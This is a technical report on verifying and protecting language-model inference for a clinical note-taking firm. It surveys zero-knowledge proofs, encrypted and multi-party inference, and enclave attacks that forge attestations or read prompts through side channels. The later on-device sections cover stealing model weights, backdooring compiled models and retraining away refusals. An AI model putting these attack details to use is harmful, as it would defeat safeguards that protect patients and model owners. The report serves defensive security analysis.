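A host that lies about the total has to send a wrong polynomial at some point, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few values. With n variables, each of degree at most d, a false total goes undetected with probability at most nd/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field that the random values come from. A sum over 30 variables has about a billion terms, but checking it takes only 30 rounds.

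Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so the protocol can reduce a claim about the whole product to a claim about one random combination of the entries of each matrix, much as Freivalds' check does. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) lists what the host must prove about every product: that the input came from the previous step, that the multiplication is right, and that the weights match the commitment. In Sable, the host proves these things for each product, working backwards from the reply to the prompt.

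The host derives each random value by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the verifier does not have to be online to supply them. The host cannot know a value before fixing the messages that the value will test. Later, the verifier recomputes the hashes, repeats the checks and inspects the committed weights at random positions. Solberg estimates that, if the hash behaves like a random function, a cheating host has about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of succeeding for each hash it tries.

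To make such a proof zero-knowledge, the host must also mask the numbers it reveals. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, warn that people in cryptocurrency often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is merely short. Without masking, about 19,000 of Sable's proofs would be enough to reconstruct the entire model. The firm already has the weights, so it could safely use unmasked proofs to check its own hosts, but it could not safely pass them on to clinics.

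### What a proof costs and covers

According to Solberg, zkLLM, a 2024 system, proved models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which extends such proofs to training, reports 130.6 seconds for the operations it covers in a 13-billion-parameter model reading 512 tokens. Softmax, the step that contains the exponentials, took more than half the time in its tests on models with one to two billion parameters. Proving is much slower on ordinary processors, where *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, with only 16 tokens of text.

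Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system tested on Llama 4 Maverick. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre processor. This takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as normal inference, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds without a graphics processor.

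The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in a 1,024-token window, including the prompt, and applies when the machine proves 24 windows together. A single window takes 58.8 seconds, and by default the proof confirms only the token that follows the window. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Solberg adds that FlashProve does not check random sampling, and that a reply the host has cut short still passes as valid.

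Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops and how the model sampled each token, using a random value that the client supplies. For Qwen2.5-32B and 4,096 tokens, generating the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one processor and costs 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check. The larger drawback is that the whole-number model's most likely next token matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions, although on two newer models the scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic stayed within 1.7 points of the originals'. The firm would have to evaluate its notes again with the whole-number model.

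In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this problem by proving replies from unmodified commercial serving software. The system's main method took 450 seconds of processor time for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Song reports that it also scales to models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Whether the method is fully zero-knowledge is still an open question.

The firm could collect the notes first and then demand proofs for only a random 1% of them, treating a refusal as a failure. A host that had used the wrong model for 300 notes would escape detection with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a system like Sable, these proofs would add about half as much computation as the inference requires. Fingerprints of a model's internal activations take even less computation, but they provide statistical evidence rather than proof.

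None of these methods has been used in practice for long. Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress". Its researchers used the proof language Lean to verify the protocol, but Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption solves the other problem, hiding the transcript. The client creates the keys and keeps the secret one. The host receives only evaluation keys, which let it calculate with encrypted numbers but not decrypt them. If Enc encrypts and Dec decrypts, then

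Dec(Enc(x) ⊕ Enc(y)) ≈ x + y and Dec(Enc(x) ⊗ Enc(y)) ≈ xy

where ⊕ and ⊗ are operations on the encrypted values. The results are approximate in CKKS, the scheme that researchers commonly use for language models, which packs many numbers into each ciphertext (encrypted message). Other functions have to become polynomials, built from additions and multiplications. Each multiplication also uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity for further work. When little is left, the host must perform a slow operation called bootstrapping to restore it.

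*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-3-8B on a prompt with 128 encrypted tokens in 21.6 seconds on eight graphics processors, and in 85.3 seconds on one. The field is moving fast. In April, *AEGIS* (2026) noted that an encrypted run of BERT, a much smaller model, needed four A100 processors for 128 tokens. By November, *TurboFHE* could run a version of BERT on one A100 in 24.6 seconds.

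These runs only read a prompt. To write text, the host has to choose each token without learning which one it chose, then feed it back into the model. It can represent the choice as an encrypted list with a single 1 among zeros and multiply that list by the model's table of tokens. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that does all of this on the server while the client stays offline. With GPT-2 small, which has only about 124 million parameters, the system took 4,630 seconds on one H100 to process the prompt and another 544 seconds to generate each token. At that rate, a clinical note of 300 tokens would take nearly two days.

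Encryption also stops the host from screening prompts for abuse in the usual way. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes running the abuse filter on encrypted text as well, which adds computation.

### Dividing the text between servers

Multi-party computation hides data by splitting it between servers. To share the number 7 modulo 101, the client could send 58 to one server and 50 to another. Each share alone is a random number, but together they add up to 108, which is 7 modulo 101. If each server multiplies its share by 3, they get 73 and 49, which add up to 21 modulo 101. No server holds a key that could decrypt the data. The data stays secret as long as the servers do not pool their shares.

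Multiplying two shared numbers x and y is harder, as neither server knows either of them. One standard solution gives the servers shares of random numbers a and b, and of their product c = ab, in advance. The servers reveal x − a and y − b to each other, which look random, and then use

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

Each server can compute its own share of the right-hand side. The main burden is exchanging messages, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of the overhead to communication.

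According to Zhou and colleagues, PUMA, a 2023 system, ran a 7-billion-parameter model across three servers at about five minutes per token. It assumes that the servers follow the protocol and that no two of them collude. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses two servers under a similar assumption and cuts the waiting time for a version of BERT by about a quarter compared with an earlier system, but it reveals the sizes of the data and the model's layers.

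The firm would therefore have to choose independent hosts. Two hosts with the same owner, or a reseller that sees both shares, would defeat the protection. The doctor's phone would have to split the transcript before the reseller received anything, and the firm would rely on contracts to keep the hosts from colluding.

Merbaum and colleagues describe a faster way to hide text from a single server when the client knows the weights. The client adds a random-looking mask x′ to its input x, receives M(x + x′), where M is a weight matrix, and subtracts Mx′. The masks come from a code that makes Mx′ quick to compute, and their security depends on the difficulty of learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography. However, every matrix product requires a message in each direction, so the client has to be close to the server. Merbaum and colleagues suggest using a trusted processor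 in the same data centre as the client, but this would help a doctor using a phone only if the clinic trusted that processor too.

### The figures side by side

The times below come from different hardware and cover different amounts of text, so they show orders of magnitude.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | Largest model shown | Time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Committed weights gave the output; weights hidden | Problems on elliptic curves | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per proof | 2024 |
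| FlashProve | Same, for the next token by default | Secure hash functions | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 58.8 seconds per 1,024-token window | Nov 2026 |
| Sable, Solberg | Committed weights gave the whole reply | Secure hash functions; weights public | Qwen3-32B | 121.8 seconds per 4,096 tokens | Nov 2026 |
| Merbaum and colleagues, checking only | Correct output | Client may know the weights | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 7 to 33 tokens per second | Sept 2026 |
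| Merbaum and colleagues, with masks | Correct output; text hidden | Learning parity with noise; client close to server | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 to 27 milliseconds of client work per token, masks excluded | Sept 2026 |
| Homomorphic encryption, You and colleagues | Prompt hidden | Lattice problems | Llama-3-8B | 21.6 seconds for 128 tokens, no text written | Nov 2026 |
| Homomorphic encryption, Kanpak and Unat | Prompt and reply hidden | Lattice problems | GPT-2 small | 544 seconds per token | Oct 2026 |
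| PUMA | Prompt hidden from each server | No two of three servers collude | 7 billion parameters | About 5 minutes per token | 2023 |

### What each method leaves unprotected

A proof of inference does not hide the prompt from the host, which needs the text to run the model and build the proof. "Zero-knowledge" refers to what the verifier learns. A clinic that received a valid proof with every note would still have revealed every consultation to the host and any reseller.

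The proof also does not show that the weights are good. If the model has a backdoor, the host can still prove that it ran the model correctly. When the weights are secret, the commitment shows only that every answer came from the same model, not what that model is. Someone has to test the committed model or compare the commitment with weights they have inspected.

The verifier also needs to know which model and input the proof covers. Solberg requires the client to obtain the commitment to the model from somewhere other than the host, since the host could otherwise commit to any model. The client must also receive the full list of tokens, including any hidden system prompt, because the host could otherwise prove a correct answer to a different question. No proof can prevent a host from refusing to answer.

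Encrypted inference, by contrast, keeps data private but does not verify what the host computes. A host that cannot read a transcript can still run a smaller model on it than agreed, and the client will decrypt the result without noticing. PUMA's guarantee likewise assumes that the servers run the agreed program. Getting both protections requires combining encryption with some form of verification, which is hard to make practical when encryption alone takes minutes per token. Deployers who want privacy and verification at close to normal speed therefore tend to turn to enclaves, which add far less overhead but make the processor and its manufacturer part of the trusted computing base again.

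## Laboratory attacks on the hardware that isolates hosted models

In tests, using an enclave on Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%. But since 2025, researchers with physical access to servers have defeated enclave protection on Intel and AMD chips with equipment costing about $50 to $1,000.

### Keeping the operator out

Normally, whoever runs a computer can read everything in its memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes enclaves as dividing control among a cloud company that runs the chip, a manufacturer that secures it, and a customer who controls the data.

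Intel's first enclave technology, SGX (Software Guard Extensions), protects part of a program. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so customers can move an existing application into an enclave with few changes.

A server's hypervisor is the program that gives virtual machines memory and decides when they run. Usually it can also read their memory. *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, explains how Intel's TDX prevents this. The hypervisor has to send its requests to the TDX module, a trusted program signed by Intel. The module keeps the page tables, which translate a virtual machine's addresses into locations in physical memory. The hypervisor can ask for changes to these tables but cannot edit them itself. AMD's chips have a table that records who owns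 each page of memory, and a separate security processor sets it up when the server starts.

Memory chips sit outside the processor, so an operator can reach the wires between them. The memory controller, inside the processor, therefore encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. Under TDX, each virtual machine has its own temporary key, stored in the controller. If the hypervisor tries to read a protected page, the controller returns a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted data.

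Language models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover those too. Nvidia's version, Confidential Computing, encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the graphics processor, and gives the graphics processor its own attestation. Some steps, including tokenization (splitting the prompt into tokens), usually stay on the main processor, so a transcript is safe only if both processors protect it.

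### Checking an enclave from a distance

Encryption would not help the firm if the host could load a different program into the enclave, such as one that copies every transcript. The firm's app therefore asks for an attestation before it sends anything. With TDX, the check works roughly like this:

1. The firm prepares a virtual machine and calculates its measurement, a hash of what the machine should contain when it starts.
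2. The host loads the virtual machine, and the TDX module calculates the measurement of what the host actually loaded.
3. The app sends a random number. The virtual machine asks for a report containing the measurement, the random number and a public key that it has just created.
4. Intel's software on the server signs the report with an attestation key.
5. The app checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the one from step 1. If everything matches, it encrypts the transcript with the public key.

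The random number stops the host from reusing an old report. For AMD's equivalent, the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) refers readers to an open-source tool that calculates the expected measurement.

The signature is only useful because a chain of keys connects it to the manufacturer:

Intel's root key → the machine's certification key → the attestation key → the report

Each key certifies the next item in a chain. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that SGX and TDX both depend on a single Intel-signed enclave, which holds the machine's certification key. That enclave should certify only attestation keys from a second Intel enclave, which signs reports. The customer's software checks the chain and whether Intel rates the machine as up to date, but these checks don't show where the machine is or who has access to it.

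### Why server chips stopped checking for old data

The first SGX chips, made for personal computers, could detect whether the data in memory was current. *Secure Content-Based Routing Using Intel Software Guard Extensions* (2017) describes how they did this with an integrity tree and numbers that the chip never used twice. In simplified form, the ciphertext was

C = E(k, a, v, m)

where k is the key, a is the address, m is the data and v is a version number that changes with every write. The chip also stored check values for the version numbers, further check values for groups of those, and so on up to a single value inside the processor. If someone put old ciphertext back into memory, the check values no longer agreed.

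The tree grows with the memory it covers. Suppose the chip encrypts blocks of 64 bytes and each check value covers eight items below it. Then 512 megabytes of memory need a tree with 8 levels and a terabyte needs 12, and a single read may require fetching several of those levels from memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel abandoned the old design in order to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. *SecScale* (2024) dates the change to Intel's server chips of 2021, which use AES-XTS, a method common in disk encryption. The version number has gone:

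C = E(k, a, m)

The same data at the same address now always produces the same ciphertext, so anyone watching the wires can tell when a value repeats. Old ciphertext also still decrypts correctly, so an attacker who restores it makes the processor read old data, and nothing in the ciphertext shows that the data is out of date. The encryption lacks freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written there.

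Newer Intel chips have an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which stores a check value with each block. The check value exposes ciphertext that someone has altered or moved from another virtual machine, but not old ciphertext restored along with its old check value.

### Recognising encrypted values

All four physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail use it only to observe memory traffic.

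The first of these attacks, WireTap, appeared in September 2025. Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted cryptographic keys from the memory traffic of servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel (2025) says the method builds a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts, which is feasible when the data can take only a few values.

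A signature shows how this can reveal a key. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the signer picks a new secret number k for each message. The signature on a message with hash h is a pair of numbers (r, s), where r depends on k and

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

Here d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to find the private key:

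d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

To calculate r, the software repeatedly copies entries from a short table, and a few bits of k determine which entry it copies each time. The copies cross the memory bus encrypted, but an attacker with a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts can recognise them and reconstruct k. Chuang and colleagues obtained an Intel key from one signing operation. The method also works against constant-time code, which is written so that its running time does not depend on secrets, because it still writes secret-dependent values to memory.

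*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts WireTap at under $1,000 and under 45 minutes. The essay's author works at Ritual, a company building a network that relies on enclaves. With the stolen key, the WireTap researchers forged SGX reports that passed Intel's verification software. They used one to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain meant to keep computation private, and received the seed that protects its secrets.

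TEE.fail, published a month later by an overlapping team, did the same on DDR5, the newer type of memory. Intel's notice about the attack, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the affected chips as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail equipment for under $1,000 from secondhand parts. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had put the cost of listening to a memory bus at about $170,000 in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, which showed that even the unencrypted addresses on the bus reveal a program's access patterns.

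The interposer could observe only one memory channel of a server that needs at least eight memory modules, so the researchers had to modify the operating system to steer the data they wanted onto that channel. An intruder with only an interposer could not have done this, but a host could, because it controls both the building and the operating system.

TEE.fail also affects AMD's newest server chips. AMD had added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from reading that memory off the wires. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from software inside a protected virtual machine. The key belonged to the virtual machine and was not one that AMD uses for attestation.

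### Altering what the processor reads

Battering RAM and DDRop change the contents of memory as well as observing them. Battering RAM (2025) works on DDR4 servers and uses an interposer that costs about $50 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that the chip checks for duplicate addresses at start-up, so the interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations that the attacker controls. On Intel machines, the attacker can then read and write SGX memory. The attack also works against AMD's SEV-SNP. The redirection is impractical on DDR5, which sends commands in a different format.

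In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues got around that obstacle in *DDRop* by blocking writes to memory. Their interposer makes the memory module discard a write and hides the resulting error from the processor, so the old data stays in place and decrypts normally. They compare the memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers, whose reader cannot tell that the latest line is missing. The parts cost $159, and the board runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas the TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down.

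On Intel TDX, DDRop targets the page tables. When the TDX module sets up a new table, it first fills the page with empty entries. The attack drops those writes, so the page keeps data that the attacker left there earlier, and the processor treats this data as valid entries. The attacker's virtual machine can then access any location in physical memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues did two things with this access:

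- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, in which the hypervisor may read its memory. The attacker's writes to the victim's settings turn into random bits, because the victim has a different encryption key, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning on the debug setting. The attacker can then copy the memory in plain form and restore the original settings, and the victim's attestation shows nothing unusual.
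- They made an untrustworthy virtual machine pass attestation. The attacker starts a virtual machine containing a backdoor, then overwrites its stored measurement with that of a legitimate one. The genuine TDX module signs a report with the false measurement.

Cryptographic integrity mode blocks the debug attack, which depends on writing to memory under another machine's key, but not the forged measurement, because there the attacker changes only data under their own key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers describe DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

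| Attack | Memory and technology | Equipment cost | Access needed | What the researchers read or altered | What they did not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4; Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Direct access to the server, under 45 minutes | Read an attestation key and forged reports | Altering memory; attacks on DDR5 or TDX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4; Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Direct access to the server | Read and altered protected memory | Attacks on DDR5 |
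| TEE.fail | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Direct access, about 15 minutes, and control of the operating system | Read an Intel certification key and a key inside an AMD virtual machine | Altering memory; stealing AMD's attestation keys |
| DDRop | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | One brief visit, and control of the host's software | Altered page tables, copied a victim's memory and forged a measurement on TDX | Reading a victim in cryptographic integrity mode; forged attestation on AMD |

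### How one stolen key affects other machines

WireTap and TEE.fail need access to only one server, but an attacker can use the stolen key anywhere. Chuang and colleagues took the certification key of a machine that Intel rated as up to date and used it to certify an attestation key they had made themselves. They could then sign reports about enclaves that did not exist. One forged TDX report contained nonsense measurements but still verified at Intel's highest level of trust.

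Suppose one of the note-taking firm's hosts has 500 servers with enclaves. The host takes one out of service, extracts its key, and runs the firm's model on ordinary machines. Whenever the firm's app asks for an attestation, the host signs a report containing the expected measurement and the app's random number, and the chain of signatures leads to Intel. The app then encrypts the transcript with a public key for which the host holds the private key. The other 499 servers still work as designed, but the firm can no longer tell whether it is using one of them.

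An attacker can use the stolen attestation key to make a fake enclave pass as genuine, so that customers send it their secrets. The key does not decrypt the memory of genuine enclaves on other machines. If a firm releases its model's decryption key to any virtual machine that passes attestation, a single forged report can expose the weights permanently. Intel could revoke the certificate of a machine it knew was compromised, but nothing in a forged report shows that it is forged.

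Systems that share a secret are even more fragile. Every validator on the Secret network keeps the same master key in its enclave. Chuang and colleagues read a private key from one enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing the machine's certification key.

Forged reports also weaken protection on graphics processors. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. This and a forged TDX report let them run an interface to a language model without enclave protection and still pass Nvidia's check. A firm that doubts the main processor therefore cannot treat a valid Nvidia attestation as independent evidence.

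*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone with that seed can derive the keys the chip uses to prove its identity and firmware version, so attestation can no longer show that a Milan server is running the corrected firmware.

### Attacks that need only the host's software

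Hornetz and colleagues studied what a host could learn about a TDX virtual machine just by managing it, assuming the host had no special equipment and could not break the encryption. Their tool, TDXRay, records which parts of its memory the virtual machine uses, without the virtual machine's cooperation.

TDX lets a hypervisor temporarily block parts of a virtual machine's memory, which it needs to do when moving the machine to another server. When the virtual machine tries to use a blocked page, it stops and the hypervisor can identify the page. By unblocking one page at a time, a hostile host gets an ordered list of the pages the virtual machine uses. Pages are usually 4,096 bytes, but the host can also detect whether the processor has recently used a particular 64-byte line by timing certain memory operations.

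In the language-model case study, Hornetz and colleagues attacked the tokenizer. To split a prompt into tokens, the tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table, and the memory locations it accesses depend on the text. The host can therefore reconstruct the prompt from a trace of those accesses. From a single trace, the researchers reconstructed prompts with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Google's Gemma 3. Some reconstructions contained errors, but a transcript of a medical consultation with some words wrong would still usually reveal the patient's condition.

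The experiments used three generations of Intel server processors, with one virtual processor for each protected virtual machine. The researchers fixed the processor's speed to reduce timing noise, which a hostile host could also do. Prompts would probably be harder to read if a service tokenized many at once on several processors, although the host also controls when each virtual machine runs.

To counter this attack, Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses do not depend on the text. They consider its effect on performance acceptable, but it protects only the tokenizer. Removing the underlying cache side channels would require new hardware. Intel excludes such leaks from TDX's formal threat model, which leaves application developers responsible for them. The note-taking firm would therefore need to know which tokenizer its host runs, then check that the measurement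 matches software containing the safer one.

*Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's enclaves in which the host changes the routing inside the server so that AMD's security processor writes to a device the host controls instead of to memory. The security processor's start-up checks pass, but the table that records who owns each page of memory remains uninitialised. The host can then read and alter protected virtual machines or forge their attestations. *SKYFALL* describes another flaw in these enclaves that lets the host's software recover a protected virtual machine's data from traces left in the processor's cache.

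Manufacturers can often stop software attacks with updates, and attestation then helps customers refuse servers without them. Updates cannot stop the interposer attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption in existing chips.

### The manufacturers' reply and the guarded data centre

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the interposer attacks work, but say they never promised that their products would withstand them. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says that its AES-XTS encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel cites a 2021 publication in which it had already described that limit, and it declined to list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*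 (2025) states that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail.

This reply is consistent with the technical documents, but it leaves customers depending on whoever guards the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that depending on a large cloud company is usually reasonable. A Google data centre has armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to get equipment past all of these, install it on a running server and retrieve the data. Several people would probably know, and any of them could report it.

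DDRop weakens this argument somewhat. The attacker needs only one short visit to install a compact board, and the rest of the attack runs in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention as possible routes technicians and contractors with access to the racks, tampering with equipment in transit, and legal orders. Guards and cameras are still a serious obstacle for an outsider or a single dishonest employee.

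Data-centre guards do not stop the host itself, because they work for it. A company that wanted to read its customers' transcripts could take a server out of its rack, install an interposer and put the server back during ordinary maintenance. The manufacturer secures the chip against the host's software but relies on the host to protect it from physical attack. A customer who distrusts the host as an organisation therefore still has to trust it not to tamper with its own hardware, which undermines the separation of roles that makes enclaves attractive.

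An enclave still makes some kinds of misconduct harder. Without one, an administrator could copy transcripts from memory with an ordinary software tool and leave little trace. With an up-to-date enclave, the host would have to find a software flaw, exploit a side channel or tamper with the hardware. The essay reports a similar view from Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing before moving to Apple. She rejects the idea that the technology can remove the need to trust the host, and sees its purpose as making forced disclosure of customer data "technically too expensive".

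Governments are harder to defend against. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. A cloud company under legal pressure might not need an interposer, because it also controls the firmware updates and network connections around the enclave. The essay also suggests, as speculation, that a government might compel Intel or AMD to hand over keys for particular chips.

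It therefore matters to the note-taking firm who hosts the model, even when every host offers attestation. A reseller might send requests to a large cloud company, which has guards and a reputation to lose, or to a small company that rents a few servers, and the TDX reports from the two look the same.

### Stronger encryption and proof of ownership

The most direct remedy is to restore version numbers and freshness checks for large memories. This requires new processors, and Chuang and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to do it at that scale. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for such hardware unrealistic, noting that Intel discontinued its older, more resistant version of SGX partly because of its performance.

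Cryptographic integrity mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. Intel recommends it as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and it also blocks the part of DDRop that reads another customer's memory. It leaves the encryption unchanged, so an attacker can still recognise repeated ciphertexts. A firm that required this mode would also still be exposed to DDRop's forged measurements, which work with or without it.

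Other proposals are meant to establish who controls the machine, on the assumption that physical attacks will remain possible. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an operator sign a statement that it owns a particular processor. The customer checks this statement together with the attestation. If the operator resets the processor's SGX identity, its identifier changes and endorsements of the old one stop working, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. At the time of the Ritual employee's essay, the system was voluntary, Intel had not released the tools for it, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

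Some cloud companies already provide their own version. Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine is running in its cloud, while Google's TDX virtual machines had no such signature when the essay appeared. Amazon's Nitro combines ownership and measurement in one signed document, but it lacks the kind of memory encryption that Intel and AMD offer, so customers have to trust Amazon outright.

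An alliance called Proof of Cloud relies on outside witnesses, instead of the operator's signature, to confirm that particular processors are under a particular provider's control. The witnesses visit the site and must check each processor separately, and someone could install an interposer after they leave. The alliance also plans continuous monitoring and automated checks based on *Proof of Cloud* (2025), but it had deployed neither when the essay was written. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which the customer accepts only individual processors on a list of those known to be in secure places.

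The firm could tell its reseller to use only machines endorsed by hosts the firm has approved, and have its app refuse any others. These measures would stop an unknown company from using a key stolen elsewhere to pose as an approved host. They would not protect against a dishonest approved host, which could truthfully sign that it owns the server and then attach an interposer to it.

If two independent hosts run the same model on the same input, a large difference between their answers suggests that one of them has cheated or made a mistake. But using several hosts weakens confidentiality, because each host that receives the transcripts or the weights is another place where they can leak. Combining enclaves with multi-party computation would require an attacker to defeat the hardware at more than one company, but the firm would lose the speed that made enclaves attractive.

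## Experiments on models that run on users' devices

Guards keep strangers away from the servers in a data centre, but a phone's user has physical access to it and may be the attacker. Researchers have demonstrated four attacks that are open to anyone whose phone holds the note-taking firm's speech model. The user can copy the model, search it for inputs that cause errors, retrain it, or change the app so that it skips a check and reports a false result.

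### Copying the weights

A phone app is delivered as a compressed package, and the model is often one of the files inside. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how many developers protect that file. They downloaded 46,753 popular Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran models on the device. In 602 of these (41%), the models were unencrypted, so anyone could copy them by unpacking the app. Protection was rarest on Google Play, where 26% of the apps with models encrypted them.

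Encrypting the model file does not prevent extraction, because the app has to decrypt the model before running it. Sun and colleagues installed apps with encrypted models on their own phones and inserted code to watch the memory. Of 82 apps, they triggered the machine-learning feature in 29 and extracted models from 18. In most of the successful cases, they copied the model after the app had finished using it, from memory the app had not erased. The extracted models were used in 347 apps, because many developers license the same models. One lending app encrypted each model and then encrypted the package containing them, but the decrypted models still ended up in memory.

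These figures are now dated. The extraction rate also does not describe protected apps in general, because the researchers chose many of the 82 apps for having widely shared models. A later result is similar, though. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research from 2019 to 2025, describes DeMistify, a 2024 tool that extracts models and writes scripts to reuse them, bypassing licence checks where necessary. It succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%).

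More elaborate methods of theft have been reproduced less often. In *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) reviewed 25 published attacks and tried to reproduce those with public code. Of the four that unpack apps or search their memory, three worked again and the fourth had no public code. Another 14 infer a model from side channels such as power use, timing or memory traffic. Only three of those had public code, and two of the three worked. A thief is therefore likely to try the simple methods first.

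Even a company that controls both a phone and its operating system may leave models readable. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 files from models that Apple builds into its products for tasks such as filtering text messages. The researchers found learned parameters in plain form in 368 of the files, although they counted some of these using a loose test of whether the data looks like ordinary numbers. They also converted 155 compiled models into a format that standard desktop software can run. Apple may not regard these models as secrets, but a smaller developer should not assume that the phone will hide its model by default.

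### Searching a copied model for errors

An attacker who can only query a model often trains a substitute on its answers, finds inputs that fool the substitute, and tries them on the original. An attacker who has the weights can directly calculate how a slight change to each part of an input would affect the output, then make the changes that most increase the model's error.

Developers often ship models in a compiled form that does not support this calculation. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* presents REOM, a tool that converts compiled models back into a form that does. Attacks using REOM had a success rate of 89.03%, compared with 10.23% for attacks using a substitute model, and changed the input only a hundredth as much. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the tool could convert 92.6% of 244 models from real apps.

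Some errors are easy to find without any calculation. Agyemang and colleagues inserted zero-width spaces, which are invisible on screen, into 20 text messages. Apple's filter for Indian English then gave 13 of them a different label. The filter's files were identical in the iPhone and iPad software they examined, and all copies made the same mistakes. An attacker who finds an error on their own phone can therefore expect the same error on other people's.

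The note-taking firm has the same problem, since all its doctors use the same speech model. In principle, an attacker could use a copy of the model to find background sounds that make it mishear a drug's dose. The firm would see no suspicious queries, because the search would run entirely on the attacker's machine.

### Retraining and altering the model

People who hold the weights can also change what the model does. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeepPayload, a 2021 attack that added backdoors to compiled models without retraining them or using their training data. It worked on 54 of 116 real Android apps.

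Agyemang and colleagues altered only 16 bytes in the weights of an Apple model that predicts whom a user will interact with. Its answer changed for seven of eight test inputs and became a tie for the eighth. Apple's devices verify a seal on the system files at start-up, but the researchers saw no further check when the model ran. They used a virtual iPhone that they had jailbroken, which removes Apple's restrictions on what the owner can change. An ordinary app could not have edited the model's file.

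Retraining matters most for language models, whose policy is partly built into the weights. If the firm moved its drafting model onto phones, anyone with one of those phones could try to train away the model's refusals. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that ordinary refusal training offers little protection once an attacker can retrain the model.

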